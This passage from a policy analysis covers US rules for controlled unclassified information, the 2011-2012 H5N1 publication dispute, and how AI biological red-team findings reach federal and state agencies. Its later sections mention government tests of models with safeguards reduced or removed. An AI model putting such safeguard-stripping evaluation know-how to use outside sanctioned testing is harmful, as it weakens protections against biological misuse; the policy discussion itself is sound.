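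Only the agency that designated the information may narrow its audience by adding a limited dissemination control, a standard restriction from the registry such as "federal employees only". An official with significant doubt about adding one should consult the agency's policy and, if still in doubt, leave it off.

An agency that shares CUI with a company, university or state government should sign a written agreement with it where feasible. The agreement must require the recipient to follow the CUI rules and report any failure to do so. It must also state that misuse can lead to penalties under applicable laws. Agencies do not need an agreement to share CUI with Congress, the courts or GAO.

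If an agreement is not possible but the agency's work still requires it to share the information, the agency must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting it. If an outside biologist receives a test report this way, the CUI rule gives the agency no way to force the biologist to protect it, whereas the SSI and CVI rules would bind the biologist directly.

### Challenges, misuse and decontrol

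An authorised holder who believes a designation is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they prefer, and the agency must protect them from retribution. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable and say how to contact the official who will decide. Until the agency decides, everyone must keep handling the information as its marking requires. A challenger who disagrees with the decision can take the dispute to ISOO, and from there it can go through the White House budget office to the President.

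This process is better than anything in the SSI rule, under which the DHS Inspector General could only publish his objections. But only people who already have the document can use it. A journalist or neighbour who suspects over-marking has to file a FOIA request, and the CUI rule, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable in court.

CUI has the weakest penalties of the four regimes. The CUI rule contains no fine or criminal offence of its own. An agency can discipline an employee for misuse if it already has the authority, and it must apply any penalties set by the law behind a category. A federal employee who knowingly leaks PCII can therefore go to prison under the 2002 Act. For CUI Basic, the consequences might be a reprimand, the loss of a job or a breach-of-contract claim, depending on who leaked it and what they had signed.

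Agencies should "decontrol" information, or remove its controls, as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection. Control can end automatically on a date or event the agency has set in advance. Any authorised holder must be able to foresee and verify the event without special knowledge. The repair of a weakness in an AI safeguard would probably fail that test unless the developer announced it, so a date would be easier to use.

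Lifting control does not authorise an agency to publish the information, because publication requires a separate decision. A leak does not end control, and an agency may not lift control to cover up a leak.

### No new secrecy, and no reach into a company's own files

An agency cannot refuse a FOIA request just because a record is marked CUI, and the same is true of any other marking. The order applies the same principle to disclosures to Congress and the courts. Much CUI is not covered by a withholding statute like those for SSI and PCII, so the agency must determine record by record whether Exemption 4 or another exemption applies.

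An agency that releases a CUI document under FOIA may still have to control its own copy, even though the requester is free to post the document online. This is because a FOIA response does not always count as public release under the CUI rule. An agency can avoid the problem by adopting a policy that every FOIA release is a public release.

The CUI rule also leaves existing whistleblower protections in place, so a marking does not change what an employee may disclose. An employee in Robert MacLean's position would have to check whether the law behind the category itself prohibits the disclosure. If it does not, the marking does not strengthen the agency's case.

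The other limit is that CUI excludes information that an organisation outside the executive branch keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from the government or someone created or held it for the government. If an AI developer tests its own model for biological risks and stores the report on its own servers, the report is not CUI, however dangerous it is. If the developer sends a copy to CAISI, the government's copy can be CUI, provided that a registry category fits, but the developer's original is still not CUI.

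A report that the developer writes for an agency under contract, however, is information created for the government, so it can be CUI even on the developer's own servers. CAISI's findings can also be CUI if it sends them back to the developer. In both cases the developer's duties come from the contract or agreement, and without one the agency can only encourage the developer to be careful. PCII has much the same gap for a company's own copy.

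### Computer security for contractors

The rule distinguishes between federal and non-federal computer systems. A system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, for example to process the agency's data, counts as federal, and the agency can impose the same requirements on it as on its own systems. If a company receives CUI only in the course of supplying some other product or service, its system is non-federal, and the agency may not treat it as the agency's own.

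For non-federal systems, agencies must normally use Special Publication 800-171, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The standard covers, among other things, who can log in, how the organisation records network activity and how it responds to an intrusion. It applies to a company when a contract or other agreement requires it. The CUI rule still refers to the 2015 edition, with updates to January 2016, although NIST has since revised the standard.

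Both kinds of system start from a "moderate" level of confidentiality, which ISOO explains is suited to data whose exposure could have significant but not catastrophic consequences. That default is sensible for personnel files or procurement records, but less obviously right for correct answers to dangerous laboratory questions, which are protected because of the worst that could follow from their exposure. An agency can choose a higher level for its own systems, but it needs an agreement to require a company that receives CUI Basic to do the same.

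A standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, would put the same CUI terms into contracts across the government. ISOO calls the clause a key element of the system. In August 2025, almost fifteen years after the order, the clause was still under review. The White House procurement office had finished with it and sent it back for another round of agency comments. Until such a clause takes effect, a contractor's obligations depend on the terms each agency writes.

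### Half the agencies, fourteen years on

Each year ISOO asks agencies about their progress in implementing CUI. Its figures for the end of fiscal year 2024 are self-reported by 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies, and cover three requirements: an internal CUI policy, physical safeguards, and safeguards for computer systems.

| | CUI policy | Physical safeguards | Computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
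| All 82 agencies, complete | 50% | 51% | 41% |
| All 82 agencies, pending | 45% | 44% | 54% |
| Commerce | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Homeland Security | Complete | Complete | No date given |
| Health and Human Services | Expected December 2024 | Expected June 2025 | Expected December 2026 |

The other 5% of agencies had not started or did not report. ISOO originally set deadlines of December 2020 for the policy and December 2021 for the safeguards, so about half the government was years late. The National Archives, which runs the system, expected to finish its own policy in January 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a date of December 2029, and the Interior Department expected to complete its physical safeguards in 2031.

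The three departments in the table are the most likely to handle AI biological findings. Commerce, the parent of CAISI, reported the most progress. Health and Human Services, which has much of the government's expertise on disease, had completed none of the requirements. Homeland Security had its policy in place but marked its computer systems "TBD", in the same year that intruders got into CISA's chemical-security system. These are the departments' own answers from September 2024, so some of the pending work may since have been done.

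The pandemic caused part of the delay by disrupting work on the policies just before the first deadline. In June 2022, the National Security Council began a review of how the government manages both classified and controlled information, and a committee considered revising or replacing Executive Order 13556. Many agencies slowed or paused their CUI work because they might have had to redo it under a new order.

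The new order had not been issued by the end of 2024. According to ISOO, the review identified some important improvements but led to no new policies. Agencies that waited for it had lost more than two years, while those that carried on at least had a working system.

### The notices of 2026

Four ISOO notices dated 2026 relate to CUI programmes. ISOO now publishes guidance on classified and controlled information in a single series because, according to its notices page, both can affect national security. The latest of the four, dated 4 November, covers only how agencies give notice when they appoint or change the officials in charge of CUI.

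On 2 September, ISOO (2026) withdrew the guidance about the White House review, along with the old deadlines, and restated what every agency's programme must contain. The list includes a CUI senior official and a CUI programme manager, training, procedures for marking, challenges and decontrol, an annual self-inspection and a yearly report to ISOO. Agencies must now announce the result of a challenge to everyone authorised to hold the information, so that one office does not keep restricting a document that another has cleared.

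Contractors get more help than before. An agency must tell the main contractor which agency-supplied items are CUI and how to identify CUI that the contractor produces. It must also explain ten other matters, including access, safeguarding, decontrol and penalties. A laboratory that tests AI models under contract would benefit most from the instructions on identifying CUI in its own work, since it would otherwise have to guess which of its results the government considers controlled.

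The notice sets no new completion date. It states that the order already requires every agency to have a programme, but that requirement also applied when half of them had not finished. ISOO can publish a late agency's status, and under the rule it can review policies and inspect programmes, but it has no obvious way to make an agency spend money on the work.

A companion notice, ISOO (2026), allows only three types of waiver. Two let an agency leave CUI unmarked while it stays inside the agency, if marking new documents or re-marking old ones would be excessively burdensome. The third suspends CUI requirements in an emergency, such as a natural disaster or a major system failure, and can apply to information that the agency shares with outsiders. ISOO wants agencies to use this third waiver only in "extremely rare cases".

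Agencies must send each waiver to ISOO within 30 days of the circumstances that prompted it. If ISOO finds that a waiver breaks the rules, the agency has 60 days to amend or withdraw it. ISOO will post every agency's waivers on its public website, which should make it harder for an agency to exempt itself quietly.

The earliest of the four notices, from 30 March, prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into an AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control (ISOO, 2026). It advises agencies to involve their information-security and CUI staff before deciding whether any other AI system is suitable. An official who receives a developer's biological report as CUI therefore cannot paste it into a public chatbot for a summary.

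The prohibition may unintentionally prevent some government testing of AI models. Evaluators test a model by giving it difficult questions, and those on hazardous biology are among the things most in need of protection. If those questions are CUI and the model runs on its developer's servers, entering them would seem to break the rule as written, because the agency does not control the servers. The notice has no exception for testing. An agency could instead run the model on suitable government computers, if the developer agreed, or ISOO could clarify the rule.

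### Documents in the wrong hands

Two months before the March notice, press reports said that a leader of CISA, the agency that runs PCII, had put documents marked for official use only into a public chatbot, the kind of mistake the notice is meant to prevent. The documents may not have been CUI, since that depends on their contents and not on the old label, and the reports are not evidence that anyone misused the documents. But CISA asks companies to trust it with information about their weaknesses, and its staff had presumably been trained on where sensitive documents may go.

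Reports in 2025 described a different failure at DHS, where a platform for sharing intelligence was open to more users than it should have been. A clearer marking might have made the CISA official hesitate, but it could not have kept the extra users out of the platform, because a marking does not control who can open a document.

### Marking errors at the Defense Department

The Defense Department reported completing all three of ISOO's requirements, so it is a good test of whether an agency that completes the programme also follows its rules. The department's Inspector General has examined its documents twice.

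The Inspector General's 2023 audit examined 300 documents containing CUI and found that 48% lacked the designation indicator block, a box on the first page that names the responsible office, the category of CUI and any limit on sharing. The audit made eight recommendations, and seven were still open in January 2026.

That month, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026), a management advisory and not a full audit, reported on a smaller set. The reviewers collected over 100 documents from four earlier evaluations, most of them about military aid to Ukraine, and grouped repeated issues of the same document, which left 40 types. Of these, 28 had no indicator block or still had the old "For Official Use Only" label.

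The remaining 12 all carried limits on who could see them, and eight were restricted to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. CUI is supposed to carry no extra limit unless there is a reason for one. Habitual restrictions stop officials from passing documents to Congress and to others who need them for official business.

Staff were only partly to blame, because the department's guidance was unclear. One training aid on its website suggested that the two restrictions allowed sharing with Congress, while another page limited sharing to the executive branch and certain contractors. The compulsory course listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it. The website also counted a missing restriction as a marking error, although guidance elsewhere treated this as acceptable, so staff who wanted to avoid an error had good reason to pick a restriction. The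 department agreed with the recommendations and had corrected its website by the time the advisory came out, but it still had to revise its main instruction and its training.

The department's own figures are much better. Its components reviewed over 48,000 documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024, and reported that the share with no indicator block rose from 9% to 11%. The Inspector General considered the problem more widespread than that. Neither of the Inspector General's samples was random, and the 2026 set came largely from one operation, so 48% and 70% are not estimates for the whole department. But components checking their own work have some incentive to be lenient.

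When the box is missing, a reader cannot easily tell why the information is controlled, which office to ask about it, or whether any extra limit on sharing applies. Someone who suspects over-marking needs those details to challenge it.

Classified documents have similar faults, despite stricter rules and decades more practice. On visits to five agencies in fiscal year 2024, ISOO checked 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" for the classification without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong duration or named the wrong authority. The classified and CUI samples measure different things, so they do not show that classified documents are better marked than CUI. But the errors suggest that classifying AI biological reports would not, by itself, ensure that they were marked correctly.

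## Attempts to restrict unclassified biological research, 2002 to 2012

SSI, PCII and CVI mostly protect information about particular places, defences and weaknesses. Scientific findings are harder to restrict, because scientists expect to publish them and because White House policy since 1985 has been that agencies should either classify the basic research they fund or leave it unrestricted. Between 2002 and 2012, officials twice sought a way to restrict biological information without classifying it. In 2002 the White House told agencies to safeguard sensitive unclassified records, and in 2011 a federal advisory board proposed sharing the details of two influenza papers only with selected readers. Neither attempt gave the government a working way to restrict unclassified findings. Congress did protect some biological information in 2002, but only information about laboratory security.

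### The 1985 rule: classified or unrestricted

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities and elsewhere. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the text of the directive, cites a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

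The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The directive excludes proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves, so it would not cover a developer's confidential tests of its own AI model.

If national security requires control over the results of fundamental research, the funding agency must classify them. It has to consider classification before it awards a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as a U.S. statute provides. An official alarmed by a grantee's unclassified results therefore cannot forbid publication just by marking them sensitive.

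Many scientists welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone that the scientific community had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole for renewed control. The exception for statutes leaves room for other restrictions, including export controls, which caused much of the trouble in 2012.

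The policy remained in force after the attacks of September 2001. That November, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice wrote that the directive would stay in effect while the administration reviewed the export controls that affect basic research (Rice 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*).

### The White House memorandum of March 2002

On 19 March 2002 the White House chief of staff told every agency to re-examine immediately how it protected information about weapons of mass destruction, and any other information that someone could misuse to harm the country (Card 2002, *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Agencies had 90 days to report their progress.

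ISOO and the Justice Department wrote the guidance attached to the memorandum. If information could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use a weapon of mass destruction, agencies were to keep it classified, or classify it if they had never officially released it. The guidance was much vaguer about sensitive information that did not meet the standard for classification. Agencies were to consider case by case whether to protect it, taking into account the benefits of exchanging scientific and technical information openly.

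The memorandum did not define "sensitive", and it gave agencies no new legal basis for refusing a request. The guidance directed agencies to consider all existing FOIA exemptions, particularly Exemption 2 for information about critical infrastructure and Exemption 4 for material that companies submitted voluntarily. Nine years later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Milner* largely ended the use of Exemption 2 for this purpose.

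Nextgov's *Latest info scrub worries public interest advocates* (2002) reported warnings that agencies might also remove information valuable for public safety. By late August the White House budget office was preparing to define "sensitive but unclassified" and had asked to meet public-interest groups about it, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sensitive but Unclassified* (2002). The government did not settle on a single system until the CUI order of 2010.

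The memorandum concerned government records, so it did not restrict what university scientists could publish. But scientists had reason to fear that a vague category for records would lead to conditions in research contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes how some federal agencies were already offering universities contracts that let officials see results before publication. Many universities were reluctant to accept restricted funding, and some had policies against it.

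In October 2002 the presidents of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, publicly objected to poorly defined categories of sensitive information. They wanted a clear line between classified and unclassified research, so that scientists and officials would know what the rules required.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report from the Academies' National Research Council, recommended that scientists and journals, rather than the government, review papers for security risks before publication. It also recommended that the government set up an expert board to advise on research that posed such risks. Many journal editors had agreed in 2003 to screen papers for possible use in weapons, while the government was considering its own rules. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The board could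 recommend that a journal leave material out of a paper, but its recommendations were not binding.

### What Congress protected: laboratory security

Congress took a narrower approach in 2002, in a law on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories must register before they can hold these agents, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps a national database of who has them and where. A thief or terrorist could use that database to choose a target. Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* therefore forbids federal agencies to release the following under FOIA:

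- registration and transfer documents, and information taken from them that identifies a registered laboratory, its location or the agents it holds;
- the national database, and other compilations to the extent that they reveal details of particular sites or transfers;
- any part of a record that discloses the security measures for a particular site or transfer;
- notices that a laboratory has released, lost or suffered the theft of an agent;
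- parts of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or the agents it holds, if the agency determines that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

An agency has to make a judgement about danger only for the inspection reports. It can withhold everything else on the list based on the type of information alone. The subsection works as a withholding statute under Exemption 3.

The prohibition applies to HHS, the Departments of Justice, Agriculture and Transportation, and any agency that receives the information from them. It also covers agencies that hold select agents and some that fund work on them. Agencies have used the prohibition, though not often. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, part of the same tally that counted SSI claims, lists 20 refusals by HHS and five by the Defense Department under the item on security measures.

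None of the five items covers research results. The subsection does not protect a paper on how a pathogen spreads, even if the paper came from a registered laboratory and the work involved a select agent. Congress also expressly left agencies' other FOIA duties unchanged, including for information about select agents, general security policies and statistics. The subsection restricts only what federal agencies release under FOIA, not what a laboratory may publish, and it does not let agencies withhold anything from Congress.

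This was an easier choice than restricting findings. Other scientists rarely need to know where a laboratory keeps its pathogens or how it secures them, so keeping these facts secret does little harm to science. They do need the details of an experiment to check it and build on it.

### Two influenza papers

The H5N1 strain of influenza, often called bird flu, rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but is often fatal. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. In 2011 two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) independently found changes that made the virus more transmissible between mammals. The results could help health officials watch for a coming pandemic, but someone might also use them to start one.

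Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led one group and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other. Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to the American journal *Science*. NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers, so it missed the chance to plan restrictions or classify the work before awarding the grants.

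The government asked NSABB to review the papers in the autumn of 2011. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also urged the government to find a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. HHS agreed. The NIH announcement of 20 December, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), called the recommendations "non-binding" and said the government was working on a system for secure access.

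The plan depended on cooperation because HHS had no authority over either journal. It had once before tried and failed to dissuade a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns. This time both journals agreed to wait, and the two groups reluctantly accepted the limits on distribution. In January 2012 they and other leading influenza researchers also paused some of their work, initially for 60 days but eventually for a year.

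### Why the government could not share the details selectively

By late March 2012 officials had given up on the system. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials told members that "various legal and security impediments" made it impossible to share the details with only some people. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), which reports his account, identifies export control as one of the problems.

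Export-control law applies to technical information as well as equipment, and sharing such information with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Fundamental research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share the results openly. When the two groups agreed to limit access to their results, they lost the exemption. The limits were meant to keep the details from terrorists, but they also made it illegal to send those details to foreign influenza scientists without a licence. Even the foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised papers only under special American and Dutch licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

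Fouchier's position was worse because he also had to obey Dutch law. David Heymann, a British public-health official, told a workshop organised by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council that the Dutch government had required an export licence under European Union rules. He said it did so because the published paper was to omit some of the results. The Dutch kept their controls after the Americans had lifted theirs. Fouchier said this was why he had not yet sent his revised paper to *Science*. He explained that once the journal had the paper, it would have a First Amendment right to publish it, and the Dutch government wanted to prevent that.

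FOIA would have been a further obstacle for any system in which a federal agency held the full papers, because no exemption fit well. The papers were not classified, the select-agent law did not cover findings, *Milner* had recently narrowed Exemption 2, and a university virologist's methods would have been hard to treat as commercial information under Exemption 4. A journal or an international body could have held the papers instead, but the US government would then have had little control over who saw them.

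Choosing who could read the results raised political problems too. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supply the virus samples that researchers study, and some had stopped sharing them freely because they felt they got nothing in return. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework that linked sharing samples to receiving some of the benefits. If the US government had decided which foreign scientists could read the results, those countries might have seen it as a breach of that agreement and sent fewer samples, leaving health officials with less warning of a natural pandemic.

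In February 2012, WHO brought together 22 people, including representatives of countries where the virus was circulating, to look for a practical solution. They asked who would decide on access and by what criteria, and how anyone could keep the details confidential among laboratories around the world. They also thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details without much difficulty, because the methods were not new. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results, but accepted that the world might later need a system for controlling access.

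### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after scientific clarifications. The majority added that the final version should not include further information that would make the findings directly usable for harm.

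The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, and that the findings might improve monitoring of outbreaks. They also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding information they needed for public health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone planning harm. They doubted the promised benefits, because natural viruses might not evolve in the same way and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous one before it spread. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH that the review process had been flawed.

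HHS and NIH accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after the Dutch controls had delayed it. The government never opened its system for selected readers.

It is hard to tell how far the lack of a secure system influenced the vote. According to GBH, members apparently had to choose between full publication and none, which was one big reason they favoured publication. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka instead said that the board now better understood how his work could help public health. The board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. Some of the twelve might have voted to publish Fouchier's paper even if a secure system had been ready.

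### Was restricted sharing unworkable, or just unprepared?

Sceptics can argue that the episode shows restricted sharing is unworkable in biology. Too many people in too many countries had a good reason to read the papers, and each additional reader would have made the details less secret. Scientists also discuss their results at seminars and conferences long before they publish, so restricting a manuscript may come too late. *Nature*'s editors concluded that restricted sharing was unworkable and announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to them.

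Others blame the lack of preparation. In December 2011 the government had no legal basis for the system, no licences for foreign readers, no secure archive and no agreed test of who needed to know, and it tried to arrange all of this in about three months while two journals waited. The experts at the WHO meeting rejected redaction for these papers partly because there was so little time. All 18 voting members of NSABB, including those who wanted full publication, thought the government needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively, and the editors of *Science* supported an international system. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the difficulties, since the government already restricts some information and vets researchers who want to handle select agents.

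The second view explains the legal failures better. A government can arrange an export licence or a withholding statute in advance, and neither depends on how influenza spreads. Restricted sharing also worked on a small scale during the dispute. Participants in the WHO meeting read the full papers under strict security, and the foreign experts at the board's March meeting read them under licence. In both cases the organisers knew exactly who the readers were, and the readers needed the papers only for a short time.

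Even with preparation, health laboratories around the world would have needed the details for years, and the United States could not have used a statute to punish a foreign scientist who passed them on. A restricted channel is therefore more plausible for a report that only a few known people need, such as the engineers repairing a safeguard, than for a discovery that doctors and laboratories everywhere could use.

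In March 2012, the government changed its procedures with a new policy that required agencies to look for dangerous projects among the research they already funded, and to agree with the scientists on how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results. NIH checked 785 projects involving pathogens and toxins listed in the policy and found ten that met its definition of "dual-use research of concern", seven of them on influenza. Advance review cannot catch every dangerous result, because some are unexpected. In 2001, for example, a pest-control project produced a finding that raised fears about smallpox vaccination.

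If the agreed measures were not enough, an agency could ask the scientists to redact their paper voluntarily, or it could classify the research or end its funding. The policy did not create the secure channel that the board had asked for. It also left the export-control problem unsolved, because research can lose its exemption from export controls if its grant requires a government security review before publication.

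## How AI biological findings reach the US government, 2023 to 2026

NIH learned what was in the H5N1 papers only when the scientists submitted them for publication. With AI, the government has tried to learn about dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2023 it ordered developers to report their tests, and since 2024 it has tested models itself under voluntary agreements. Biological findings enter federal files under different laws depending on the arrangement, and in some cases outsiders cannot tell which law applies.

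### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of very large AI models to report to the Commerce Department. The order was concerned with models that might pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

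The order set its thresholds by the amount of computing used in training. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a specialised biology model could qualify with a thousandth of the computing other models needed.

Companies had to report the results of their red-team tests and the safety measures they had taken. Until NIST issued testing guidance, the order required the reports to include any results on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

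The legal authority came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Under the same section, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

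This was strong protection for a biological red-team report. The company did not have to show that the information was commercial, and no official had to judge how dangerous it was. The clause did not need to cite Exemption 3 because Congress wrote it long before 2009. But a company could keep a harmless or embarrassing conclusion as secret as a dangerous transcript just by asking. The clause also covered only disclosure, so unlike PCII, it did not limit how regulators could use a submission.

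The duty itself had a weaker legal basis. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the government had used section 705 only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and that a complex reporting system with no end date might not have survived a legal challenge. They also doubted that BIS could share the information with other agencies on the scale needed. That mattered for biology because most of the government's expertise on disease is in the health agencies.

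In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required companies to answer follow-up questions, but it never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

The secrecy clause is in the Defense Production Act, not the order, so revoking the order should not have exposed reports that companies had already filed. But Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, including section 705. If that section lapsed, the protection of old AI reports could become as uncertain as that of the chemical-site files.

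### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, test their new models. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Two months earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had noted that it was still unclear what information the two institutes could legally share.

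In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

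Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. People in several departments may therefore see a biological finding. O'Brien and colleagues thought companies might worry less about reporting to the institute because NIST is not a regulator. This is less reassuring if staff from regulatory agencies see the results, and NIST's announcement does not limit what those agencies may do with them.

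The company wrote the report under the 2023 duty, but under these agreements it hands over a model and the government may write the report itself. Exemption 4 is less reliable as a result, because a requester could argue, as with the government's hearing-aid tests, that the company supplied the product and the government produced the results.

### The legal form of the agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could solve part of this problem. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory and a company can contribute staff, facilities and other resources to a joint research project. The laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information it gets from the company. It may also withhold the project's results from FOIA release for up to five years after they are produced, if they would have counted as such information had the company supplied them.

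If CAISI's agreements were CRADAs, its own findings could get much the same protection as a developer's. But the laboratory could choose not to withhold the results, and only commercial results would qualify. Protection would also last at most five years, which suits a safeguard weakness better than a laboratory method that stays dangerous for decades.

The public evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the agreements are not CRADAs. NIST called each of the 2024 agreements a memorandum of understanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs". For the three newer companies, NIST referred only to "agreements" and mentioned neither the cooperative-research statute nor FOIA.

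The statute defines a CRADA by what each side contributes, so a memorandum could qualify if its terms met that definition, whatever its title. But the texts of the 2024 agreements are not public. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST declined to share them because of "commercial sensitivities".

Unless the texts show otherwise, it is safer to assume that the five-year shield does not apply. CAISI would then have to rely mainly on Exemption 4. A promise of confidentiality in a memorandum would help protect the developer's material, but it could not make a government test result count as information obtained from the developer.

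### Classified tests and the Energy Department

The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. If an official properly classifies a result, the government can withhold it under Exemption 1, which covers classified national-security information, regardless of who produced the result or whether it is commercial. However, the engineers who had to fix the model could read the full finding only if they had clearances.

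The Energy Department has some of the facilities for this work. O'Brien and colleagues list classified test sites at its national laboratories among its strengths. They also report that the 2023 order required the department and DHS to design evaluations for dangerous capabilities, a requirement that ended when the order was revoked. NIST's 2026 announcement does not mention the Energy Department or specify whether any of the classified tests concern biology, so it is not evidence that the department is involved in CAISI's biological work.

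The department's experience with nuclear secrets would be only a partial guide, because the law on nuclear information is much stricter than the law on biological information. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information on nuclear weapon design even when a private person produces it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, someone who prompted an AI model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, although the use of AI raises new legal questions.

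Biology has no equivalent law. Officials can generally classify a biological finding only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. CAISI's own results could meet that condition, but a developer's report on its own model, stored on its own servers, generally would not.

### Reports to state governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to regularly give the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Under the Act, catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

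Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, including harm that results from a catastrophic risk. A worrying red-team result does not in itself count as one, since nobody has been harmed. It would normally reach the state only in a risk summary, which need not include the test questions or transcripts.

The Act exempts the summaries and the incident reports from the California Public Records Act. As with PCII, the exemption depends on the type of document, so the state does not have to show that a particular page is commercial or dangerous.

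SB 53 also requires developers to publish information about new models, including summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Because public safety is a separate ground, a developer can remove a hazardous laboratory detail without claiming that it is a trade secret.

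California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks. The state's public records exemption does not bind federal agencies, so an agency that received a copy would need its own ground for refusing a FOIA request, most likely Exemption 4. Any protection under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, or Illinois's SB 315 would not bind federal agencies either.

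### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's next attempt to get early access to AI models focused mainly on hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

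Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention biology. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but unremarkable at hacking would not be covered under the order. An official studying a covered model might learn about its biological capabilities, but the order contains no instructions for handling such a finding.

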